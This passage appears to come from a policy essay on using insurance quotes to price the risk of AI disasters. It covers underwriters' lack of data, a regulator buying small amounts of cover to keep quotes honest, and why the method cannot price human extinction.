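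Underwriters have hardly any data on AI disasters either, and they charge extra for that uncertainty, so their prices would probably overstate the risk. An underwriter also loses no money on a careless quote if no one can buy the policy. The regulator could reduce that problem by buying a small amount of cover at the quoted price.

The method works only for disasters that leave both the insurer and its customers in business. An insurer could charge almost nothing to cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.
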